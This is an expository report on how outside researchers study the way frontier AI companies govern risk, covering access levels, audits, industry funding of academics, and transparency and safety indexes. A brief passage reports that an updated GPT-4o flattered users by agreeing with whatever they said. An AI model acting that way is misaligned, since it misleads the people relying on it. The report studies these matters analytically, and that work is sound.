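# Academic partnerships with AI companies and the study of how those companies govern risk

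## What AI company governance consists of and who can observe it

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each company decides which dangers to test a new model for, what result would be bad enough to delay a release, and which safeguards to keep running once customers have the model. The people who make these decisions work inside the company, and most of what they write down is not shared outside it.

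University researchers who want to study an AI company's decisions about risk need the company's cooperation or some substitute for it. An academic partnership gives them something outsiders lack, such as a model before its release, a dataset, money, or time with staff. What they can learn depends on which parts of the company they can access. For example, a researcher with full use of a powerful model but no contact with staff can learn a great deal about the model but almost nothing about who decided to release it.

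Research on governance practice examines what a company actually does to identify, decide on and control risk, as distinct from what its policies promise. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the company as a whole is the right unit to examine, because risk arises from the interaction between its software, computing hardware and governance. The paper proposes a new auditing industry, and several of its authors work for organisations that might carry out such audits. It is also the most detailed account so far of what an outsider would need to see.

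### From written policy to daily operation

Governance practice has four layers. The top layer is written policy, which includes the company's safety policy (its published rules for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results) and internal rules that outsiders never read. The second is the process meant to apply the policy, including teams, committees, checklists and lines of escalation. The third is particular decisions, such as whether to release a given model this month. The bottom layer is daily operation, which covers whether filters, access controls and monitoring work when nobody is preparing for a launch.

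A company can do well at one layer and badly at the next. It can write a strict policy but never staff the team that would apply it, or run a careful process and still make a poor decision. Sociologists of organisations call a gap between formal rules and daily work "decoupling".

A hypothetical case shows where the evidence ends up. A company's policy requires extra safeguards before it releases any model that gives a novice substantial help in breaking into computer networks. Three weeks before a planned launch, the safety team finds that the new model completes six of ten attack tasks, up from two for its predecessor. Some engineers object that the tasks are too easy for the result to be meaningful. The team adds a filter that blocks suspicious requests and reruns the test, and the model completes one task. A committee approves the release based on that result. Two months later, a product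 team loosens the filter because it has been blocking customers who do legitimate security work.

| Step | Record | Who holds it | Could an academic see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company sets the rule | Safety policy, plus drafts and objections | Policy and legal staff | The final text, yes; the drafts, no |
| Safety team runs the test | Logs, scores, number of attempts, exact model version | Safety team | Only what the company chooses to summarise |
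| Engineers dispute the result | Messages, a memo, the results of the rerun | The people involved and their managers | No, unless someone agrees to talk |
| Committee approves the release | Minutes, sign-offs, conditions, any dissent | Executives, lawyers, perhaps the board | No; only the release itself is visible |
| Company reports its tests | System card, the document that a company publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards | Public | Yes |
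| Product team loosens the filter | Configuration log, monitoring data, complaints | Engineering and product teams | The effect, perhaps, by querying the model; the reason, no |

Everything the company has published in this case could be true. A reader of the policy and the system card would conclude that the rule had worked, because a test raised a concern, the company added a safeguard, and the score fell. But a researcher who queries the model in the third month may find that it helps with attacks. She can't tell whether the original test was weak, the committee knowingly accepted the risk, or somebody changed the filter afterwards. These failures occur at different layers, and each would need a different repair.

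The case also leaves out the earlier decision to let staff use the new model, which they may have done for weeks before anyone discussed a public launch. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review of unsettled questions at each stage of managing AI risk, reports that companies have become more open about external releases, but that outsiders know far less about how they decide on internal use. It cites researchers who suspect that formal mechanisms for such decisions may be largely absent. Outsiders also cannot fall back on testing the product, as they usually would, because they cannot query a model that is only used internally.

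### Degrees of access

Public documents provide the lowest level of access. Anyone can read a safety policy or system card and compare it with last year's or a competitor's. These documents are good evidence of what a company has committed to.

The next form of access is ordinary use of a model, which the technical literature calls black-box access. The researcher writes inputs and studies the system's outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI auditing, argues that any auditor should have at least this access. Outputs are concrete evidence about the specific system being examined, the auditor can design new tests instead of relying on old records, and the method works whatever the system's inner design.

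*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes several kinds of deeper model access. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the system's inner workings. White-box access is full access, including the weights (the numbers a model has learned in training), its internal activations, and the ability to train it further. What the paper calls de facto white-box access falls between the two, and lets researchers run any process they like on the model but not copy its weights. The paper's claim that black-box access is insufficient is compatible with the argument for black-box access as the minimum, since a minimum can be necessary without being enough. Ziosi and colleagues also call for more than black-box access, and cite studies in which testers who saw only outputs missed risks.

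Even white-box access to a model does not include the company's internal records and staff, which are a separate degree of access. The 2024 paper on black-box access calls part of this "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how a company developed and deployed a system. Its examples are mostly technical, such as source code, training data and the findings of internal evaluations. Brundage and colleagues go further and list incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes, decision logs and interviews.

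The highest degree is observation of decisions as people make them, with freedom to publish what one saw. In the constructed case, a researcher would be in the room when the committee heard the objections to the test. She would learn things that minutes don't record, such as whether anyone felt able to argue for delay.

Brundage and colleagues turn a similar ordering into four "AI Assurance Levels", each with a list of what an audit at that level could and could not detect. At the first level, a small team spends a few weeks on one system, with black-box access to several versions of it, a limited set of internal documents and some interviews about reporting lines. The team could catch glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documentation, but not gaps between the documentation and what people do. Detecting those requires the second level, which involves months of work, records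 of governance decisions, and interviews with staff in safety, security, policy and product teams. Auditors at this level must still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is deceiving them. At the third level, auditors would review major decisions as they happen, with authority to look anywhere. The fourth would aim to catch deliberate deception by a well-resourced company. Brundage and colleagues call the third level very difficult at present and the fourth infeasible.

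These claims describe how the levels were designed, and nobody has yet tested them by planting a known governance failure in a company and counting how many audits at each level found it. Still, the line between the two lower levels is plausible, and the study of governance practice begins there. Most outside work stays below that line. In their survey of the field as of December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and that assessments rarely dealt with risk governance or safety culture.

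Deeper access to a company does not necessarily bring more freedom to publish. Under the auditing proposal, boards and executives (and in some cases regulators) would get the full report, while everyone else might get a summary or a redacted version. An auditor could therefore see nearly everything and tell the public very little. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the company chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and sometimes could veto negative results. The public may learn more from a researcher who conducts ten interviews with an unconditional right to publish than from one who spends a year inside a company without that right.

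### Model access and organisational access

Model access is permission to query or examine a model. Organisational access is permission to see internal records, speak to staff or observe decisions. Neither can replace the other. In the constructed case, a researcher with unlimited model access could measure how well the filter blocks attacks, but she would not know whether the committee had seen the first test result. The committee's full minutes would show her who argued for what, but not whether the ten attack tasks were a good test.

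Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which a correct finding about one component can mislead about the company, and call them abstraction errors:

- An auditor may examine the flagship product while a riskier internal or customer-specific version runs elsewhere.
- The company may change a filter, a tool or a setting after the test, as the product team did in the constructed case.
- Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, for example when software chains a model's answers into a long series of actions.
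- A well-defended public interface may sit in front of poorly defended storage for the model's weights, and a thief who takes the weights takes them without the safeguards.

A researcher with only model access can fall into all four even if she makes no mistakes in her tests. Ziosi and colleagues add a more basic caution that capability tests measure what a model can do, not the risk it poses. The risk also depends on who can use the model, what obstacles they face, and how quickly anyone would notice, and much of that is a matter of organisation.

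Experts have not agreed on how to give outside assessors meaningful access while preventing theft, misuse and disclosure, and Ziosi and colleagues classify this problem as a lack of consensus. Some proposals tie the depth of access to the level of risk, with technical controls that range from limited queries to secure computing environments in which an assessor can check a model's parameters. The review also raises "mutual privacy", a problem that researchers have barely explored. The company wants to protect its designs, and the assessor wants to protect her tests and results, since a company that sees the questions in advance can train its model to pass. The review classifies the independence of assessors as a shortcoming in implementation, because people broadly agree on what should happen but it mostly isn't done.

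### Why companies refuse

Companies withhold information partly because they compete with each other. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) connects the growing number of rival developers with less openness about data and model design, though some developers publish some of these details, as with Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek. Security is a real reason too. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies. Companies also withhold details of how someone might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons, because a published account could serve as instructions.

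Both reasons justify withholding detail. In the constructed case, they would cover the attack tasks, the design of the filter and anything that would help a rival train a better model. But the company could publish the date of the committee meeting, the job titles of those who approved the release, whether anyone dissented, and whether the product team had to ask permission before loosening the filter, all without helping a competitor or an attacker.

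Studying governance sometimes does require access to sensitive material. To judge whether the engineers were right that the tasks were too easy, a researcher has to see the tasks. If the company withholds them, she can report that staff disagreed but not who had the better argument. Other industries handle this problem by controlling how people read sensitive material. In mergers, "clean teams" examine a rival firm's secrets in isolated digital rooms and stay out of decisions that the secrets could influence. Auditors can work on company premises, on monitored devices, under a nondisclosure agreement. Similar controls can be built into software for studying AI models. The software group OpenMined has tried out a secure environment with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, though so far only on small systems outside production.

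Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already open their files to financial auditors, security testers and possible buyers. Companies can therefore share secrets when they want to. But academics have much less bargaining power than buyers, who offer money, or auditors, who provide an opinion that investors require, because an academic offers a paper that might be unflattering.

Legal liability and reputation differ from trade secrets as grounds for withholding records. Brundage and colleagues stress that a good audit can help a company in court by documenting that it took reasonable care. But an opponent could use the same file if it shows that staff knew of a danger and the company went ahead. These worries can reasonably justify having a lawyer check for personal data, or delaying disclosure while a case is open. As general grounds for refusal, they have no natural limit, because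 they would cover any record that might embarrass the company, and most easily the records of its worst decisions. A company that fully accepted this reasoning would disclose nothing, or only what made it look good.

Staff time is a more modest objection. Interviews take hours from busy people, and somebody has to find and clear the documents. That is a reason to accept two projects instead of twenty, but not a basis for choosing which two.

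A company might refuse access even if its lawyers, security staff and managers were all satisfied, because it would bear the burden of disclosure while the public, regulators and competitors got much of the benefit. Brundage and colleagues raise this concern about audits: if only some companies take part, the responsible ones bear the burden and the others do not. They answer that audited companies would win customers and get better insurance terms. Those incentives could work for a certificate that a sales team can show to a bank, but it is hard to see them working for an academic study that appears two years later and certifies nothing. They also propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. Academics have no comparable way to put pressure on a company, so they depend on persuasion, except where governments have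 begun to impose legal duties to disclose.

### Internal audit

An internal audit team could see most of the records in the constructed case without any special agreement. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) defines internal audit as a team that evaluates whether a company's risk management, controls and governance are adequate and effective. The team is part of the company but independent of senior management, and it reports directly to the board of directors, usually to its audit committee.

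Schuett places it in the Three Lines Model, a common way to divide responsibility for risk. The people who build and sell the product have first responsibility for its risks. Risk specialists support and challenge them. Internal audit is independent of both groups and tells the board whether the arrangement works. In the constructed case, the product team owns the filter, and the safety team should question any change to it. An internal auditor would later check the configuration log, notice the change, and ask who had approved it.

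In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) list evidence such an auditor might use, including organisation charts, policies, internal reports, control designs, interviews, incident records, system logs and code. The list covers all four layers of governance. They also compare audits of models, of the surrounding systems and of governance. They judge that a governance audit costs least, disrupts releases least and stays valid longest, because committees and lines of authority change more slowly than models do. They reached this ranking by reasoning and did not test it, but if it is roughly right, it weakens the complaint that studying governance would take too much of a company's time.

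Frontier AI companies do not seem to have used this kind of assurance much. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence in late 2025 that it extended to company-wide governance or to compliance with safety policies. Pressure to use it has grown since. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories must give their board or an equivalent body responsibility for assurance about how they manage the gravest risks, though they can choose who provides it. In the United States, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They committed to internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, receives reports from both the team and the auditor. The accord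 is voluntary and carries no penalties, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, and it does not specify what the external auditors must test. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that, at a meeting in early December, the signatories agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to aim for a first board committee review by 31 January 2027.

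All this could help a director, but it changes little for an academic, since the findings go to the board, not to outsiders. The findings may also not be fully candid. Schuett warns that senior management can capture an internal audit team, and that the team's value depends on whether particular people can spot bad practice. Studies from other industries link internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud, but well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors. An academic who gained access to internal audit reports would find them very useful for identifying a company's problems, but would be relying on accounts written by the company's own employees.

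### Academics, nonprofit evaluators and government institutes

Academics are one of three kinds of outsider who ask frontier AI companies for access, and companies have reason to treat each kind differently. Academics are funded by university salaries and research grants, and some of the grants come from the industry. They usually work slowly because their research involves ethics approval, fieldwork and peer review. They rarely hold security clearances, and export controls can restrict which nationalities may see certain technical information, which causes difficulties for research groups with members from several countries. Their careers depend on publication, and universities often refuse contracts that let a sponsor suppress results. This makes academics valuable to the public, but it also gives a cautious legal department a reason not to work with them.

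Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the company that test its models or examine its safety claims. The best known are nonprofits such as METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. They can work within weeks, fast enough to keep up with a model release. Some have begun to place embedded assessors, who work inside a company for a period with some of the access that employees have. But evaluators need the company's goodwill for access and sometimes for money, and they usually work under confidential contracts, so they have to negotiate what they may publish. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings has to consider whether it will get access to the next model. The categories also overlap. Schuett notes, for example, that METR regards itself as a research organisation and not as an auditor.

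Government institutes are publicly funded and can arrange clearances for staff who need to see classified material. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. Collaborations with government institutes have also involved some of the deeper documented access, including access to internal documentation. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and keep enough experts to do most of this work. Institutes also answer to ministers or officials rather than to readers. They may have good reasons to keep a finding secret, but outsiders cannot easily check those reasons.

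The three also differ in funding. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an audit at their lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the next level a million dollars or more. Few academics who study governance could pay for the second kind from an ordinary grant. They may not need to, because much of that cost is for technical work, and interviews and documents are cheap once someone agrees to provide them. Academics' slow pace also matters less for studying governance than for testing models. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a peer-reviewed test of one model may describe a product that customers have already abandoned. For governance and safety culture, Brundage and colleagues think a deep assessment once or twice a year is enough, and an academic with access can roughly keep to that schedule.

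## Counts of papers, citations and funding

Company research papers are public, so an academic can count them without asking for access. Such counts can show how much AI research comes from companies, which risks company researchers write about, and how many academics have taken company money. They give little direct evidence of governance practice, since a committee that approves a release does not write a paper about it. But they help explain why so few people can study that committee independently.

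### Industry's share of AI research

In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented the shift of AI research from universities to companies. Companies hired 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. Their share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Company image-recognition models had on average 29 times as many parameters as academic ones. The researchers used parameter counts as a rough measure of computing power.

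Industry's share of leading models has stayed high. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), puts it at over 90% of "notable" models, a broader group than the ten largest that the *Science* paper counted. The parameter comparison is harder to update because frontier companies have stopped reporting parameter counts, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*. The computing power used in training can still be estimated independently. The 2026 report finds that it has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022 for notable models, and since companies make nearly all of those, most of the increase is presumably theirs. The figures on talent are older, and the PhD series ends before ChatGPT's release.

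The share of AI papers that come from industry depends heavily on how it is defined. According to the *Science* count, 38% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2020 had at least one company co-author. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten conferences and found company funding in only 11% of the 2020 papers. The two studies covered different conferences, but most of the difference probably comes from what they counted. Company employees rarely acknowledge their employer as a funder, and some academics don't mention their company grants. The funded share fell to 9% in 2022, which could mean that companies were withdrawing or just publishing elsewhere.

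### What companies and universities publish on safety

Strauss, Moure and colleagues made the most detailed count of safety research in their preprint, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). They compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). From 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, they identified 1,178 on safety and reliability, with 383 in the company set and 795 in the university set. The peer-reviewed version, published under the same title in *IEEE Access* (2026), gives the same totals for both sets. The more detailed figures below come from the preprint.

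Most of the papers counted here as "governance research" are technical. Policy and governance is one of eight categories, and the companies consistently gave it little attention.

The papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research, and from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose work the database partly or wholly lacks. The collection excluded system cards and product announcements. A keyword search of titles and abstracts cut it roughly in half, and an OpenAI language model then rejected about two-thirds of what was left. A model also assigned each safety paper to exactly one category. The preprint does not report how often these labels matched a human reader's, and it is inconsistent about which models did the work. The single-category rule put several papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, under "alignment" (work on making models behave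 as people intend), although the definition of another category, post-deployment risks, mentions sycophancy.

Strauss and colleagues then divided the credit for each paper according to where its authors worked. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, they credited OpenAI with half the paper and half its citations.

| After adjusting for authorship | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
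| Generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Citations | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Average citations per paper | 22 | 78 |
| Share of papers on safety and reliability | 12% | 16% |
| Share of papers on high-stakes deployment | 6% | 4% |

Google DeepMind had more citations than the four most-cited universities combined. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities, though only Google DeepMind also published more papers than any of them. Even after Strauss and colleagues adjusted for topic, a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1%.

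The real gap is probably wider, because the data don't include OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations. Adding it would raise OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters, so a single paper can change these totals substantially.

The last row of the table has attracted the most attention. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words connected with medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright, factual errors and a few other areas where deployed AI could do serious harm. They found 67 company papers and 217 university papers, which are 4% and 6% of *all* the generative AI papers in each group. The team's summary, the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), says that 96% of the companies' safety research covers only concerns that arise before deployment. The tables don't support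 that, because the companies had only about 255 safety papers after the adjustment, and many of the 67 were not among them. Across companies and universities together, only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers had the safety label.

The keyword lists were also narrow. The medical list contained "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a paper that referred only to patients would not have matched. In a separate check, Strauss and colleagues used two language models to classify the abstracts of papers on testing and evaluation. Between 15% and 35% were classified as dealing substantively with what happens after deployment, with little difference between companies and universities. Research on deployment does seem to have a gap, but 4% is a poor estimate of its size.

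Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. Commercial incentives don't easily explain why universities, which have no product to protect, still reached only 6%. Universities lack the companies' records of how people use the products, which might account for the low figure. The pattern within the 4% fits the commercial explanation better. Universities published 53 papers on misinformation and the companies published 8, but the counts were much closer, at 28 and 24, for hallucinations and other errors, which customers notice and complain about.

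### Academics' financial ties to technology companies

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, searched the public CVs and websites of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for ties to 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from at least one of the companies. Including graduate funding and past jobs, such as internships, raised the figure to 125 of 148 (84%). By this broader measure, 32 of the 33 professors who had published at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015 had ties to the companies.

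That last figure excludes another 16 ethics researchers who had published too little about their funding to classify. If none of them had ties, the share would be 65%. The study also counted a summer internship 15 years ago the same as a current grant. Even at 65%, most of the people at these universities who wrote about AI ethics had at some time received money from the industry. The four universities are among the richest and best connected in the field, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against generalising from them.

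Nobody seems to have counted the industry ties of AI safety researchers, though AI companies now offer academics grants and computing credits for safety work. The closest recent study concerns social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) traced the ties of 1,210 researchers who wrote 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They found that 49% of the articles had an author with a recent tie to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X that the journal's disclosure rules would cover. Readers could have learned of a tie from the article itself in only 20% of cases. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

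Even these figures are probably too low. The team compared the CVs of some of the journals' academic editors with public records, which contained only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Abdalla and Abdalla relied on what professors chose to post, so they probably missed ties too.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of the 17 people who wrote a widely read 2024 article on how evidence should guide AI regulation did not disclose their industry affiliations. One of the five was a vice president of AI research at Meta.

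### Findings, questions and careers

A financial tie is not evidence of influence. Critics of industry funding make at least three claims: that it changes what researchers find, which questions they ask, and who gets hired. The evidence for each claim is different.

The evidence that funding changes findings comes mostly from other industries. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reviews some of it. Drug trials paid for by manufacturers report more effective drugs, and tobacco-funded scientists were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer. The paper also describes how results in technology research could shift without any fraud. A Meta study of benefits to well-being used a loose threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.1, where a smaller p means that chance is a less likely explanation). A collaboration between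 Meta and academics on the 2020 US election used a stricter threshold and corrected for testing many outcomes. It estimated that leaving the platform cut votes for Trump by 2.6%. The p-value was 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it, so the effect did not count as significant, though it would have passed the threshold in the well-being study. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, and the example doesn't prove that anyone wanted to please Meta, but it shows that a choice few readers notice can determine whether a result counts as significant.

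None of the studies above compares the conclusions of funded and independent AI safety researchers on the same question. Strauss and colleagues counted topics and citations, and Abdalla and Abdalla counted industry ties. The claim that funding affects researchers' conclusions is plausible by analogy, but the analogy is a weak basis for doubting any particular paper.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues provide more direct evidence about which questions researchers ask. They sorted their 295 articles into five groups according to shared references. Industry ties were unusually common in work on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in work on the dynamics of the platforms themselves, as one would expect if companies preferred research on their users to research on their products. However, the other three groups showed no clear difference, and the team says it can't definitively show that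 funding redirected anyone's attention. Companies may have funded people who already studied misinformation, which the 2025 review calls "industrial selection". This can still reshape a field, because the chosen researchers can publish more and advance faster even if they say only what they believe.

The companies' own employees concentrate on alignment and testing in their publications, but this is little evidence of what academics would have studied without company grants.

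The evidence on hiring mainly shows that companies recruit many academics. Besides the PhD figures, Gnewuch and Ruas cite earlier research in which a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. Strauss and colleagues point out that some later return. This movement must reduce the number of independent researchers, but it doesn't show that universities prefer to appoint or promote people with company funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that authors with six or more social media papers in the top journals almost always had industry ties. Funding could have built those careers, or companies could have sought out people who were already successful. Telling which came first would require following researchers from early in their careers, and such studies of university hiring in AI are missing.

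Defenders of company research reply that companies pay for and publish safety work that nobody else could do. They have a strong point, because only a company can study its most capable model before release or see how millions of people use it afterwards. The companies in the Strauss study also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety than the universities did. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports experts' views on research with human participants. One expert suspected that the AI safety community was somewhat prejudiced against academia because much of the good work had come from elsewhere. Another wanted companies to become more academic, so that their research would be more rigorous than internal product tests.

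Only companies can do some of this research, partly because they don't share the data. Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations with its Claude models, gave the public information that no academic could have collected. But Strauss and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it covered people who used Anthropic's own app and left out businesses that built products on its models. Anthropic made that choice, and outsiders could not fill the gap. The argument that only companies can do the work is also much less persuasive for research on governance, which depends mainly on interviews and documents. It is hard to see why a company's own staff would be the best people to study how its committee approves a release.

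### What a count of papers misses

A company that publishes less may be doing less research or keeping more of it private. Between 2023 and 2024, output fell at several of the institutions in the Strauss study, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues cite press reports that the company was holding back research for competitive reasons. Scientists at technology companies generally need approval to publish, so a company may have tested its models for persuasion many times without publishing a paper on it. In the constructed case of the weakened filter, a count of papers would have missed the safety team's test, the engineers' objections and the committee's approval.

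Citations are also a poor measure of quality. Researchers cite a paper because it is good, but also because it introduced a product they use or came from a famous laboratory. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of company-funded papers at the ten conferences were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with public or non-profit funding and 2% of those with none. Better research, bigger budgets or better publicity could explain the difference.

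Publication also does not mean that a company used the research. Researchers at Anthropic had been publishing on sycophancy since 2022. In spring 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and users complained that it agreed with whatever they told it. In its review, which the AI Disclosures Project quotes, OpenAI admitted that it had no deployment tests for sycophancy. It was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet made that work part of its release decisions. Outsiders learned this because OpenAI chose to publish the review.

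## Studies of published company documents

Several research groups have scored and ranked AI companies based on their safety policies, system cards, annual reports and web pages. This is a more direct way to study governance than counting papers, because companies at least name the relevant committees and rules in these documents.

### From a sentence to a score

Researchers who study published company documents choose a set of indicators, select companies, collect their documents, code the documents against the indicators, and invite the companies to correct the record. An indicator is a question with a rule for answering it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives each indicator a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of an adequate disclosure. A company gets a point if its disclosures satisfy the rule.

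One indicator is "the board reviews release decisions". The transparency index has a similar one, "oversight mechanism", which covers whether an internal or external body reviews core issues with a model before deployment. If a coder finds the sentence "The board's safety committee reviews every major release" in a company's safety policy, the coder checks it against the notes and awards the point.

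Three companies could publish this same sentence and have very different practices. At the first, the committee reads the full test results, questions the safety team for two hours and has once delayed a launch. At the second, the committee gets a two-page summary the evening before a launch and approves the launch by email. At the third, the committee hasn't met since the policy came out. All three would get the point, but a company whose board carefully reviews every release would get nothing if the company had never said so in public. If the researchers sent that company its score, it could earn the point in an afternoon by adding a sentence to its website.

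Coders could apply a stricter rule that requires the date of the last review or the number of releases the committee has delayed. A company that had never held a review would then have to invent one to earn the point, and an invented review is easier to disprove than a general claim. Wan and colleagues do something like this for rules on how customers may use a model, with one indicator for how the company enforces them and another for enforcement statistics. They have no matching indicator for the oversight body.

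Coders also disagree about what a passage means. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had people independently code a sample of 500 passages from company documents for whether the company acknowledged a risk from AI. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of people scored between 0.43 and 0.72. The language model that did the first round of coding agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with each other, scoring 0.64 to 0.88. A person then checked every final classification. Small differences between companies' scores may therefore reflect who coded the documents.

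### What a transparency score measures

The 2025 transparency index scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources that go into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. The accountability group has only three indicators, which cover the oversight body, whistleblower protection and commitments to governments.

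The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025. It is hard to tell how much of the fall reflects reduced disclosure, because the team substantially redesigned the indicators for 2025 and scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The new entrants can't explain the whole fall, since companies scored in both years also lost points, including 14 for OpenAI, 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral. But those companies were scored on different indicators in the two years, and Mistral prepared its own report in 2024 but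 not in 2025. Individual items are better evidence that companies disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

The earlier rise also had an unusual cause, a change in how the information was gathered. For the first edition, the researchers collected public information themselves. For the second, they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. At three smaller developers, new disclosures accounted for roughly half of the points. Getting that information published was an achievement, but under this method a score depends partly on how much work a company's staff put into answering, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

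What a company discloses also matters, and a total transparency score can be misleading about this. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the first edition, developers earned on average 62% of the available points for describing their models' capabilities and 24% for describing the risks. IBM scored 95 in 2025, but that total doesn't measure how well it governs risk. Around the same time, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online list of companies' published policies, noted that IBM had summarised its governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks. The two findings are compatible, since a company can disclose a great deal about its data and computing power without having any plan for catastrophic misuse.

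### Comparing commitments

Safety policies deal with governance more directly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies nine recurring elements, including when to test a model, who is accountable and how the company will update the policy. METR provides excerpts and background for each element. These show, for instance, that the policies of xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while those of Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular domains.

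This approach is less convenient than a ranking, but it preserves the policies' exact wording. That matters because "the board will review" and "the board may review" could easily earn the same point in an index. METR describes the accountability element as "intentions to implement both internal and external oversight mechanisms", and a policy can record only intentions. Such comparisons also go out of date quickly. METR published its latest edition in December 2025, before Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its policy.

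The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies by expert judgement instead of a points system. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, most of them academics, then gave letter grades for the domains they knew best and could weigh the indicators within each domain as they liked. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell how far the experts disagreed.

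| Company | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
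| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

(The index gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The score is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+.)

The panel's comments are more informative than the grades. Reviewers noted that OpenAI's policy lets the company's leaders override its Safety Advisory Group, and that Meta's gives the board no power over deployment decisions. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Researchers can establish findings like these from documents alone, because they can see from a policy's text whether it gives anyone the authority to stop a release.

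Other parts of the index have less to do with governance. It credits companies for answering the institute's own questionnaire and for endorsing a public call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could reasonably decline both and still run a careful release process.

### What companies answer when asked

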